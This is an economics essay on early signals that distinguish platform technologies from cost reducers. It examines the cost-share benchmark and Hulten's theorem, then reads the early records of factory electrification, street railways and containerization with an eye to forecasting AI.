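# Early signals that separate platform technologies from cost reducers, and how to track them for AI

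## Platform technologies and cost reducers

New technologies raise output in different ways. Some make one step of production cheaper, while the products, firms and methods around that step stay much as they were. These are cost reducers. Others become something that firms build on: they invest in order to use the technology, invent products that depend on it and rearrange their work to suit it. These are platform technologies. (The term has nothing to do with app stores and online marketplaces, which people also call platforms.)

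The distinction matters for forecasting a new technology's effect on the economy. The gain from a cost reducer is fairly easy to estimate in advance from its price and how much users spend on it. A platform's gain is harder to estimate because it depends on inventions that nobody has made yet, and it can be many times larger. Economists still disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) is a platform or a cost reducer.

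*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the contrast with the light bulb and the dynamo. Cheap incandescent bulbs let people see better at work and have fewer accidents. Productivity grew faster while workplaces installed them. Once nearly every workplace had them, output per hour stayed at its new level, but its growth fell back to the old rate. The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, had a longer-lasting effect. Factories that replaced their belts with wires and motors saved energy, which was a one-time gain like that from the bulb. But electric power also let factories rearrange production, and inventors developed new processes such as making steel from scrap in electric arc furnaces. Each of these changes raised growth temporarily, and because their effects overlapped, growth stayed high for longer.

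Baily and colleagues note in a footnote that demand for electric lighting led to central power stations, so even the light bulb was not purely a cost reducer. Whether a technology is a platform or a cost reducer therefore depends on how people use it as well as on the technology itself.

### The criteria for a general purpose technology

The closest term in economics to "platform technology" is "general purpose technology". *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995) gives three criteria for it. The first is wide use, which means that many sectors need the technology because it performs some generic function. For the steam engine and the electric motor that function was continuous rotary motion, and for electronics it is binary logic. The second is continuing improvement. A kilobit of computer memory cost more than four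 dollars in the early 1970s and less than one cent by about 1990. The third, which best separates a platform from a cost reducer, is invention in the sectors that use the technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this "innovational complementarities". Research and development in those sectors becomes more productive when the underlying technology improves.

These criteria reinforce each other. When computers became cheap enough, banks wrote software to process transactions and changed their procedures to match. That gave chip makers a larger market, which made further improvement worthwhile, and those improvements made new uses affordable. This cycle can also stall. A chip maker earns only part of the value its customers create, and neither side knows what the other will invent next, so both invest less than would be best for the economy. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe the result as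 "too little, too late". This makes early evidence hard to interpret, since slow invention by users may reflect a coordination problem rather than a lack of potential.

The criteria are also a matter of degree. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) point out in *General Purpose Technologies* that most technologies meet each of them to some extent. They found that electricity had spread more widely across industries than information technology, which had improved faster and prompted more invention. Because a technology can be far ahead on one criterion and unremarkable on another, the comparison doesn't yield a single score.

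### The cost-share benchmark

A simple calculation gives the criteria something to push against. Suppose that a technology does nothing except make one input cheaper. The expected saving is then:

proportional fall in total cost ≈ cost share × proportional fall in the input's price

If a factory spends 5% of its costs on power and power becomes 40% cheaper, its total costs fall by 5% × 40% = 2%. Even free power would save only 5% if the factory kept working the same way. Multiplying the cost share by the price drop gives the cost-share benchmark, which is the gain to expect from a pure cost reducer.

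Hulten's theorem, published by the economist Charles Hulten in 1978, justifies the rule for a whole economy. As Baqaee (2025) explains in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, if one industry becomes 1% more efficient, total output rises by 1% times that industry's sales as a share of the economy. For small changes under perfect competition, this holds regardless of supply chains, available substitutes or how easily workers change jobs. Every buyer values a good at its market price, so spending on it measures what a little more of it is worth. Moving resources from one use to another brings no extra gain, because they are worth the same in both.

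Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates AI's effect on GDP from the fraction of tasks it affects and the average cost saving on those tasks. A response, *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, accepts that the equation is simple but objects that it leaves out the most important channels, including the use of AI in research. The disagreement is over whether AI will behave like a cost reducer, as Acemoglu's method assumes, and not over the arithmetic.

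The benchmark is useful because its assumptions are restrictive. If the factory in the example reports savings of 10%, cheaper power cannot explain all of them, since the factory spent only 5% on power. Something else must have changed, and the usual explanation is that the factory reorganized its work. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg make this point about electric motors, which contributed both by lowering energy costs and by letting owners redesign their factories. A gain larger than the benchmark is evidence of reorganization but not proof, because the factory may have hired a better manager or bought better machine tools in the same year. The evidence is stronger when many adopters show such a gain and similar non-adopters do not.

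### Where the benchmark fails

Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small changes. A large change in an input's price also changes its share of spending, which the calculation depends on. In Baqaee's example, global oil sales rose from about 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, after a series of supply shocks, so a disruption of the same size would have done about four times as much damage in 1980. EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* compares the American electricity industry with Walmart. Both have sales of roughly 3% of GDP, so the theorem gives them equal weight, although an economy would surely suffer more from losing its electricity. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends the theorem to large changes, but this version requires much more information, including how easily firms can substitute one input for another and how supply chains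 connect firms.

Substitution also matters in the more ordinary case where an input gets cheaper and users buy more of it. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives a formula for this. If people speed up a share *s* of their work by a factor *β*, and *ε* measures how readily they shift towards the faster tasks, then:

new output ÷ old output = ((1 − *s*) + *s* × *β*^(*ε* − 1))^(1/(*ε* − 1))

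The same formula applies to a cheaper input. In the factory example, the saving is 2% if no substitution is possible (*ε* = 0), about 2.5% if *ε* is 1 and about 3.2% if *ε* is 2. To reach 4%, double the benchmark, *ε* would have to be nearly 3. So when the price of a small input falls modestly, substitution can explain a saving modestly above the benchmark, but a saving far above it still suggests reorganization.

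This no longer holds for large changes. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) considers a fivefold speed-up on a tenth of someone's work. The benchmark implies 8.7% more output for the same time. With *ε* at 1 the gain is 17.5%, and with *ε* at 2 it is 40%. Someone who observed a 30% gain could not tell from that number alone whether the work had been reorganized or people had done more of the task that had become faster.

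New products cause the most trouble. Cunningham asks what would happen if someone learned to turn lead into gold and the price of gold fell by 99%. Most people spend almost nothing on gold, so the benchmark gives a gain of almost zero. But once gold is cheap, manufacturers might use it in all sorts of goods. If people then spent 1% of their income on it, the same rule, with the new share, would imply that their real income had doubled. Neither figure is right. When the cheaper input is a good substitute for others, the share from before the change understates the gain and the share from after it overstates the gain, so the two figures bracket the truth. (For inputs that are hard to replace, the errors run the other way.)

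Reports of time saved with AI can overstate the gain. Cunningham describes spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would otherwise take eight hours. Cunningham would not have spent eight hours on them without ChatGPT, so the true gain is much smaller than the doubled working day those figures imply.

### A dispute over definition

Economists disagree on what makes a technology "general purpose", and the choice of definition affects whether anyone can recognise one early. In the published version of their paper, Jovanovic and Rousseau define it by its results, as a method important enough to have "a protracted aggregate impact". This is reasonable for historians, but under this definition nobody can identify such a technology until the impact has arrived.

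Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, instead define these technologies by their technical character and treat economic effects as a separate question. They list six characteristics. The technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, it makes other inventions possible, and some of those inventions transform economic, social or political life. It also has no close substitutes, has a wide range of applications, and starts out crude and then evolves.

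Bekar and colleagues' main example in favour of keeping effects out of the definition is the laser. Lasers are used everywhere from astronomy to hospitals to shop tills, and they have made many new things possible, yet they caused no great disruption. Bekar and colleagues argue that this is because lasers fitted into the existing economy, so firms did not need to restructure to benefit. If economists had defined the category by disruption, they could not ask why lasers were different. However, the definition does not exclude effects entirely, since the list still requires inventions that transform economic or social structures, which is a kind of effect.

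The requirement that there be no close substitutes is contentious too. Bekar and colleagues use it to answer the economic historian Alexander Field, who had objected that a loose definition might admit the felt-tipped pen. But Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reply that almost every technology has substitutes, and they leave the requirement off their own list. The gas and electricity industries, for example, were still competing for household customers in the 1930s. Dropping the requirement seems right for early identification, because a new technology nearly always competes with an older one in its first years.

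For the shipping container, the main question in the dispute is whether a technology with a single purpose can qualify. Bekar and colleagues offer two definitions that differ in one phrase. The narrower one requires many uses across the economy, while the broader one, which they prefer, also accepts a technology with a single use if most of the economy uses it. The broader definition includes the printing press, the railway and the three-masted sailing ship.

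A container has one use, carrying goods, so it fails the narrow definition but is a plausible candidate under the broader one. It is not an established general purpose technology. A table of sixteen examples that Baily and colleagues adapted from work by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar includes the railway and the motor vehicle but not the container. The classification depends heavily on what counts as the technology. Rua, an economist at the Federal Reserve, describes the box as the most visible piece of a system that also includes ships, trains, trucks, cranes and storage facilities. Bekar and colleagues similarly treat a general purpose technology as an evolving body of knowledge rather than a single device.

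A "platform technology" is therefore not quite the same as a "general purpose technology". The laser meets the technical definition of a general purpose technology, but firms did not reorganize around it. Firms did reorganize around the shipping container, though it is debatable whether the container is a general purpose technology. The behaviour of users is what matters for a forecast.

### What to look for early

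A technology's technical characteristics are visible early but do not settle whether it will become a platform. According to Bekar and colleagues, observers saw early that biotechnology and nanotechnology had the potential to become general purpose technologies, while the computer and the internet came as a surprise. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right characteristics but never became efficient enough to spread. Economic impact does settle whether a technology is a platform, but it arrives late. In between, users do things to make a technology profitable, and three of these are candidate signals.

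One signal is complementary investment, which is what users spend on buildings, training, software and new procedures to make the technology useful. A cost reducer needs little of it. Much of this investment is intangible, meaning that it leaves no physical asset, and national accounts mostly miss it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, review research that emphasizes how much these costs differ between firms. In one study they cite, hospitals that adopted electronic medical records without a large local pool of health technology workers still had higher costs six years later and had seen little benefit. Complementary investment is a sign that users expect a large return, but they may be wrong. It can also push the measured gain below the benchmark at first, in the pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

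Organizational redesign, meaning a change in the order of work, the division of tasks or the boundaries between firms, is a more direct signal. Banks used earlier forms of AI to detect fraud, and detection improved, but Agrawal and colleagues observe that the workflow around it hardly changed, as is typical of a cost reducer. Their illustrative model of an emergency department that uses AI to predict heart attacks shows why redesign is difficult. At a predicted risk of 15%, doctors and administrators both want to begin with a cheap stress test. At 50%, administrators would go straight to the more expensive and definitive procedure, while doctors would still test first. Better predictions create a new conflict, and the hospital may have to change its billing, its liability rules or its division of authority before the tool is worth having.

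The third signal is the appearance of new types of firm. The three-masted ship led to the joint-stock company, which let merchants raise capital for long and dangerous voyages. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that more firms entered and left the stock market in the electricity and information technology eras, and that new firms invested more relative to established ones. There is also a theoretical reason to watch new firms. Hulten's theorem assumes that production adjusts smoothly, so it excludes gains from new suppliers. Baqaee reports that adding 1% more suppliers lowered a Belgian manufacturer's unit costs by around 0.3%. However, entry is a noisy signal because cheap finance can fill an industry with start-ups that sell the old product in the old way, so the type of firm matters more than the number.

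### Three outcomes

A technology is a cost reducer if it shows none of these signals and its users gain about as much as the benchmark implies. It can still raise the level of output a good deal if it lowers the price of an input with a large cost share, as the light bulb did, but growth returns to its earlier rate once everyone has it.

The next possibility is a platform on the scale of electricity. Firms invest and reorganize, some industries change completely, and productivity grows faster for decades. This is what most economists mean when they call AI a general purpose technology. In 2025, Baily and colleagues concluded that there was "substantial evidence" that generative AI was one. The updated version, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), describes the evidence as "suggestive" instead.

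Transformative impact means economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution, well beyond what electricity or computers brought about. People often confuse it with the previous outcome. According to an IMF article (2025), AI will need new kinds of organization, as steam and electricity did, and may affect productivity sooner than earlier technologies did, but the growth may still not be spectacular. On this forecast, AI would be a platform technology without having transformative impact.

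The three signals can help distinguish a cost reducer from a platform, but they are much less useful for distinguishing a platform from a transformation, because heavy investment, redesigned work and new kinds of firm should appear in both cases. Evidence on how AI affects research may help more. Baily and colleagues distinguish general purpose technologies from "inventions of methods of invention", such as the microscope, which make research cheaper and so can raise the growth rate for as long as the research continues. If AI does this across many fields, growth could rise far more than the reorganization of offices and factories would suggest.

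## Reading the early record of electrification

Factory electrification is a well-documented case of firms reorganizing around a technology, so it is a good test of whether complementary investment, redesign and new types of firm are visible early. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the history from engineering journals and society meetings of the time, which lets readers separate what people knew then from what historians worked out later.

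According to Devine, a factory probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began to sell electric power. The first decade after that ended in 1893, although other start dates are defensible. An observer in 1893 could have read the trade press, attended engineers' meetings and consulted the 1890 census.

### The adoption figures

The census figures would have been discouraging. In 1889 electric motors in American factories had a total capacity of just over 15,000 horsepower, or 0.3% of the roughly 5.8 million for all machinery. *Power Comparative Summary 1870 to 1900*, by Hopkins and Bond, reprints a census total of 5.95 million for 1890, which gives the same share. The next national count of motors was for 1899. If capacity grew steadily between the counts, electricity's share was still a little under 1% in 1893. Jovanovic and Rousseau likewise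 estimate that the median manufacturing industry reached 1% in about 1894.

A share this small is consistent with a platform in its first decade, but also with a technology that is about to fail. The growth rate was more encouraging, but it was also weak evidence, because almost anything that starts from zero grows fast for a few years. Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower in 1885, and about 250 of them were running in American cities by late 1886. The largest had 15 horsepower, so their combined capacity was at most 3,750 horsepower. Three years later, factories alone had at least four times as much.

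The mix of users was more informative. Over a quarter of the 1889 capacity was in printing and publishing, where clean, steady and easily controlled power mattered most. Devine's 1982 study, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, quotes an 1890 account of a Boston banknote printer that ran all its presses on one 10-horsepower motor. The motor took up less than 18 cubic feet, while a steam engine for the same work would have needed 10 to 15 times the space. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that industries' ranking by electric share in 1889 correlated 0.71 with their ranking in 1899 and 0.64 with their ranking in 1929. An observer could have learned from the early users which industries would lead, but not how widely electricity would be adopted.

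### Three ways to drive a factory

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove everything. It turned metal line shafts, about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter countershafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Other belts ran between floors through holes in the ceiling, which also let fire spread. The shafts and belts turned from morning to night, no matter how many machines were in use. Estimates of the share of the engine's power lost in turning the shafting range from about a third to three-quarters. If the engine or a line shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or in the entire factory.

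Factories first used electric power by replacing the steam engine with a motor. They kept the shafts, belts, pulleys and clutches, and left every machine where it was. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, which Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University visited in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms.

By 1891 engineers had worked out when this electric line-shaft drive would save money. A steam engine of 5 to 10 horsepower typically burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while one of 500 to 1,000 horsepower could run on 1.5 pounds. A small workshop therefore saved money by buying electricity from a station with a large engine. A large mill usually did not, unless electricity let it use cheap, distant water power. Both owners were comparing the cost of turning the same shafts, so someone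 who looked only at these installations would have been right to call the motor a cost reducer.

Group drive splits a factory's machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short line shaft. The engineer H. C. Spaulding proposed it to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in 1891. He thought manufacturers were using electricity only to bring power to a building, when it could also distribute power inside. With group drive, a factory could stop one department while the others kept running, and a broken shaft stopped only the machines on it. The shafts could point in almost any direction, so managers could bring related operations together in one shop. Floors and walls no longer needed holes for belts, so many manufacturers paid less for fire insurance.

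Unit drive gives every machine its own motor and removes the shafts. Machines can then stand in the order in which work passes through them, and cranes can move overhead where the shafts used to be. Light reaches the floor, no oil drips from above, and the factory can add a new wing without rehanging shafts. But unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, whereas a shared motor only had to meet the group's average demand plus a margin. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines. The idea was already public, though, as Spaulding's 1891 paper described a printing house that could run without shafts or belts.

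### Redesign that an observer could have seen

In February 1892 the trade journal *Power* described the Edison works in Schenectady, New York, which became part of General Electric. The works was probably the first large factory to use group drive. Forty-three motors with a combined 1,775 horsepower turned 5,260 feet of shafting in perhaps 40 separate shops. Their combined horsepower was more than a tenth of the motor capacity in all American factories three years earlier. Management said that no other way of distributing power over nearly twelve acres of floor would be economical. The factory is weak evidence of demand, because the company made motors and its salesmen could use the factory as an advertisement.

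A textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, is more convincing because its owners had no motors to sell. They built the mill near a river in 1893, then found no practical mechanical way to carry power from the water wheels to the machines. Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske each offered to generate direct current at the river and send it to large motors that would turn the mill's line shafts. Under those bids, electricity would have done the job of a thousand-foot cable. S. B. Paine, a salesman for General Electric, instead offered alternating current and seventeen 65-horsepower motors, each driving a group of machines. The motors would hang from the ceiling, take up no floor space, and put less dirt into the air. They also would not give off sparks, which were a fire hazard in rooms full of lint. The owners accepted Paine's bid, although it was the most expensive.

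These buyers paid extra for what the motors would do for the rest of the mill, whereas a buyer who only wanted cheaper power would have taken the cheapest bid that supplied it. This was only one contract, and the owners may have cared more about fire risk than about layout. Still, the premium a buyer pays over the cheapest way of doing the old job is a useful signal, because it is visible at purchase, years before productivity data exist, and does not depend on anyone's estimate of the gains.

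The clearest redesign came in 1897, four years too late for the observer of 1893, when the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Middletown, Connecticut, with shops in six wings at right angles to the main building. Turning the shafts in the wings from a shaft in the main building would have required a troublesome arrangement of belts, and Devine thinks the company would probably not have chosen this plan without electricity. Around the same time, the country's largest nut and bolt factory, near Niagara Falls, was using group drive to run specialized shops. A company can resell or move a motor more easily than it can change a building, so a factory designed around a technology is stronger evidence of commitment than any count of motors.

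### The benchmark and the reported gains

The cost-share benchmark multiplies an input's share of cost by the fall in its price. For group drive, fuel for generating electricity was usually between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of a unit of output, and Devine gives 20% to 25% as a typical saving in coal. The direct saving was therefore between 0.1% (0.5% × 20%) and 0.75% (3% × 25%) of total cost.

The coal figure is less certain than "typical" suggests because it comes from one firm, the Morris Safe Company of Readville, Massachusetts. In 1895 the firm estimated the savings in its new plant by comparing it with another shop that did the same kind of work. This uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion, since even free fuel would have saved no more than 3%. Devine puts the full cost of driving machinery, including equipment, maintenance and labour, at less than a tenth of total cost and probably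 closer to a twentieth, so free mechanical power would have saved a manufacturer about 5%.

Manufacturers reported much larger gains. Crocker summarized several of their reports in 1901 and concluded that electric driving often raised output by 20% or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. This conclusion covered electric driving in general, not only unit drive. These output gains can't be compared directly with the benchmark, because each extra unit still needs materials. If materials were half of total cost, output gains of 20% to 30% would lower the cost of each unit by about 8% to 12%, which is more than ten times the largest fuel saving and well above the 5% from free power.

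There are several reasons to discount these reports. Crocker did not survey a sample of firms, and firms disappointed with their motors had less reason to speak at a technical meeting. Crocker had also co-founded a motor manufacturer, Crocker-Wheeler. The economy was booming too. According to *Statistics of Electrical Manufactures*, a trade estimate for 1899, business had been reviving strongly since late 1897. In a boom, factories produce more with the same machines and floor space, whatever the power source.

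Individual cases are stronger evidence. The Dunnel Cotton Manufacturing Company in Pawtucket, Rhode Island, reported over 25% more output and fewer defective goods. The US Government Printing Office, which did not sell motors, reported 15% more output from its pressroom, worth $45,000. It considered the saving in power insignificant by comparison, although its own measurements showed that the saving was large in percentage terms. When 13 presses ran as a group, each impression took 0.553 watt-hours, against 0.485 with individual motors. When only five of the 13 ran, the group system used more than 0.83 and the individual motors still used 0.485. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, went further and said he would be willing to install electric drive even if it took several times as much power as shafts and belts.

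The reports are evidence that enthusiastic early adopters gained more than the benchmark, but not that the average factory gained 20% to 30%. An observer in 1893 could have calculated the benchmark but would have had little to compare it with, since the earliest report dates from 1895.

### New firms and the street railways

New types of firm appeared almost at once. The central power station sold electricity to many customers from one plant. The Census Bureau's *History and the Census* explains that Edison put the first commercial one in the United States in New York's financial district to be near customers and investors. The Thomas A. Edison Papers' *List, Edison Electric Light Co, June 1883* shows that by the middle of 1883 Edison's system had 15 central stations and 373 isolated plants (plants that served a single owner), including some abroad.

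But for a long time these firms were mainly in the lighting business. Hopkins and Bond's *Central Electric Light and Power Stations United States* gives census figures for 1902, when 3,620 stations had operating earnings of $84.2 million, about $70 million (83%) of it from lighting. Motors were at first a useful sideline, because they used power during the day, when few people needed lamps. Most factories with motors generated their own electricity, which powered 60% to 70% of motor capacity between 1899 and 1909. A rising count of central stations in 1893 was thus a sign that electric light was succeeding and had little to do with factories.

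Utilities became more important to factories later. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free, because factories did not get the productivity gains automatically. Its sales department, under Sarah Sheridan, used engineers to sell customers a complete service for driving their machinery. Free advice from a supplier on reorganizing the customer's work is a more specific signal than the number of suppliers.

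Electrical manufacturers also multiplied and merged, and General Electric was formed by a merger in 1892, but their sales are hard to interpret. The trade estimate for 1899 put business about 40% above 1898, but part of the increase came from higher prices for materials and labour. Stock market data are no clearer. The surge of new listings that Jovanovic and Rousseau found for the electricity era began only in 1895, after our observer's decade. Across 15 manufacturing industries, those with more new listings were slightly more electrified by 1929, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

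Street railways gave a much stronger early signal, though it was still ambiguous at the end of 1889. *Rapid Transit in Cities*, a census bulletin by Adams from August 1890, covered 56 large cities with 3,151 miles of line. Horses and other animals worked 74.6% of this, electricity 8.3% and moving cables 8.1%. A reader could not have told from those shares that electricity was about to win and cable to disappear.

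Annual figures for Massachusetts street railways made the shift to electricity clear within three years. Based on the track lengths in *Street-railways*, the electric share was 26% in 1890, 43% in 1891, 66% in 1892 and 81% in 1893. Factories did not reach a similar share until the 1920s. It therefore helps to look at the sector where a technology is moving fastest, and to have annual data, since the national censuses of factory power were ten years apart.

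If motors had merely replaced horses on the same routes, however, this would be a story about a cost reducer. The better evidence is in what the companies built next. A census table that Hopkins and Bond reprint in *Number of Companies and Miles of Single Track* gives national figures for 1890 and 1902:

| Power | Companies, 1890 | Companies, 1902 | Miles of track, 1890 | Miles of track, 1902 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
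| Electric | 126 | 747 | 1,262 | 21,920 |
| Animal | 506 | 67 | 5,661 | 259 |
| Cable | 55 | 26 | 488 | 241 |
| Steam | 74 | 9 | 711 | 170 |
| All | 761 | 849 | 8,123 | 22,589 |

Electric companies added far more track than the horse lines had ever had, and the whole network nearly tripled. But street railways were already growing quickly before electricity. The mileage in Adams's 56 cities rose by 86.5% between 1880 and 1889, or about 7% a year, and electric lines made up less than a fifth of the increase. The national network grew by about 9% a year from 1890 to 1902. The two growth rates measure slightly different things, but they do not suggest a dramatic acceleration.

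The location of the track matters more than its length. In 1890 these lines were almost all in urban areas. By 1902, according to *Street and Electric Railways in the United States 1902*, much of the track lay outside cities, towns and villages. Companies had started to run electric trains between towns, which horses could not have done at a useful speed. The Census Bureau's full report on that year, *Street and Electric Railways*, has sections on these interurban lines and their influence on steam railways and local shops. The interurban railway was a new kind of business that affected other industries, and by then the motor had clearly done more for street railways than replace horses at a lower cost.

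### What happened after 1893

Factories took another three decades. Devine gives the capacity of electric motors alongside indexes of output per hour of work and output per unit of capital in manufacturing:

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 4.8% | 146 | 70 |
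| 1909 | 24.7% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53.1% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78.4% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by 1.3% a year between 1889 and 1919 and by 3.1% a year from 1919 to 1953. In the 1920s alone, it grew by more than 5% a year. Output per unit of capital fell for forty years, then rose by 50% over the next ten years.

Even after adoption became substantial, it was a poor guide to productivity. Between 1909 and 1919 electricity's share of capacity rose from a quarter to over half, but output per hour grew by only about 1.1% a year, the slowest of the decades after 1889. This slow growth is also a reason to doubt that Crocker's reports were representative. If every factory that switched had gained 25%, the rise in the electric share from 5% to 53% between 1899 and 1919 would by itself have raised output per hour by about 12%, or 0.6% a year. Actual growth was about 1.2% a year, slightly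 slower than in the 1890s. Other sources of growth may have weakened, but it seems more likely that most factories gained much less than the ones Crocker heard from.

The kind of drive probably explains much of this. Nobody collected comprehensive data on which system factories used, so Devine infers it. Engineers were still debating group and unit drive in 1926. Machine tools had to change too. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their products for individual motors, but the engineer F. B. Duncan argued that lasting progress required tools designed for the motor from the start. Such tools were probably not common until after the First World War. Power capacity per unit of capital was almost flat from 1889 to 1919, then rose by more than a third in ten years. Devine attributes this rise mainly to unit drive, which had a larger total motor capacity.

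The share of new machine tools with built-in motors would have been a better signal than horsepower, because it would have measured how far another industry was redesigning its products around electricity. Observers could have calculated it every year from the makers' catalogues.

### Why the gains came so late

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, gave the best-known account of the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper for the American Economic Association. According to HNN's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, David pointed out that a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. This is true of the national statistics but less true of the trade press, which had covered Schenectady, the Keating factory and the Government Printing Office by then.

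David gave two main explanations. First, factories that ran on steam or water power were still serviceable, so replacing them did not pay. Their owners added motors to the existing equipment, and the old layout limited what electricity could do. Second, cheap power from utilities arrived late. Large regional stations brought down the real price of electricity and overtook factories' own generators only after about 1914. In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants, which they could lay out on a single storey around unit drive. Devine's evidence fits this account. Utilities had more success with firms that were building new premises than with firms that already had generators, and one shoe factory in Maine kept its electric line shafts until 1962. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the argument, David also stressed that such transitions depend on particular circumstances and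 on the path already taken.

David later co-wrote the main objection to a purely technological version of this story. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) argue that electrification coincided with a separate upheaval in the labour market. More than a million Europeans a year emigrated to the United States in the decade before 1914, until the war interrupted the flow and legislation then ended it. After 1920, the real hourly wages of industrial workers were 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective and workers changed jobs less often. Electrification and the changes in the labour market reinforced each other, because electrified plants were vulnerable to disruption and so needed reliable workers, while unit drive gave individual workers more control over their machines.

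Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together, rose by 76% in manufacturing in the 1920s, and its growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The breadth of this surge does not favour either electrification or higher wages as the explanation, since both reached every industry. But output per unit of capital also rose in 15 of 17 industry groups, and it rose most where electrification had gone furthest. Higher wages alone should have lowered it, because firms would have used more machinery and buildings to save labour. The rise therefore points to electricity as a necessary part of the explanation, although industries that electrified faster may also have been better run.

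International comparisons make it hard to believe that electricity alone was enough to cause the productivity surge of the 1920s. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add Japan to their earlier comparison with Britain. Japanese factories started later and copied others' methods, and by 1930 they had switched to electricity more completely than American ones. Their total factor productivity growth rose from 2.2% a year in 1908–1920 to 4.3% in the 1920s, while the American rate jumped from 0.2% in 1909–1919 to 5.3%. David and Wright suspect that the war had held back American factories and left them with more to catch up on.

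By the end of the 1930s, Britain had electrified its factories about as thoroughly as the United States, but productivity growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. British wages had also risen sharply, so neither electrification nor expensive labour alone can explain the American surge. David and Wright suggest that American firms had longer experience of adapting to high wages, and that American high schools supplied more workers who could learn new routines quickly. Britain was also losing export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s, so the comparison cannot separate these causes, but it does show that two countries can electrify to a similar extent and see very different productivity gains.

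## Reading the early record of containerization

On 26 April 1956 a crane at Newark, New Jersey, lifted 58 aluminium truck bodies onto the deck of the *Ideal-X*, a converted Second World War tanker. Five days later the ship reached Houston, where trucks took the boxes to local factories and warehouses. Malcom McLean, who organized the voyage, had built one of the largest trucking companies in the United States but had no experience of shipping. The container's first decade, counted from this voyage, ended in 1966, when shipping lines began regular container services between the United States and Europe.

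American, British and French railways had tried sealing goods in boxes before the Second World War, and some American lines charged for a container by weight, whatever was inside. In 1931 the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal transport regulator, ruled that a railway could not charge less for a container than for the same weight of the most expensive commodity in it. The economist and historian Marc Levinson writes in *The Box* that containers then no longer made economic sense on the railways. An observer who watched for the invention of the container would have been 25 years early. The changes that mattered between 1956 and 1966 were in the equipment and rules around the box.

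### Why the box alone saved little

In the 1950s a typical ocean-going ship carried about 200,000 separate crates, bags, barrels and bales. *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time* (Levinson, 2017) describes how dockworkers took each item off a truck or railway wagon and put it in a warehouse. When the ship was ready, they carried the item to the dock, stacked it on a pallet and winched the pallet into the hold, where other workers unloaded and stowed it. At the end of the voyage, dockworkers reversed the process. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) reports that ships often spent two-thirds of their productive time in port.

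They also reproduce a cost breakdown that Eyre published in 1964, for sending one truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy in France:

| Stage of the journey | Share of door-to-door cost |
|---|---|
| Ports | 48.7% |
| Ocean crossing | 24.4% |
| Inland freight to the American port city | 14.3% |
| Inland freight in Europe | 8.6% |
| Local freight near the ports | 4.0% |

This was only one shipment, but a 1954 study of the freighter *Warrior*, which Levinson recounts in *The Box*, found a similar pattern. The voyage from New York to Germany accounted for 11.5% of the cost of moving the cargo, while handling it at the two ends accounted for 36.8%. The handling share would have been higher, but German dockworkers earned less than a fifth of American wages. A faster or more efficient ship could therefore reduce the total cost only slightly, and most of the possible savings were on the docks.

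Suppose a factory packs its goods into a metal box and nothing else changes. The gear on an ordinary ship can't lift a loaded box the size of a truck, and the hatches are too small for it. *Necessity Of Containers*, a New Zealand newspaper report from April 1967, quotes a speaker who complained that dockworkers still had to lower cargo through "a little hole" in the deck. If the port at the other end has no truck or wagon that fits the box, someone has to unpack it on the dock, which brings back the handling the box was supposed to eliminate.

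McLean therefore had to start with the equipment. He took the truck bodies off their wheels so they could be stacked, and hired engineers and naval architects to design containers, cranes and ships, because suitable ones did not exist. The first purpose-built container crane entered service on 9 January 1959. It could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times what an average gang of dockworkers could move.

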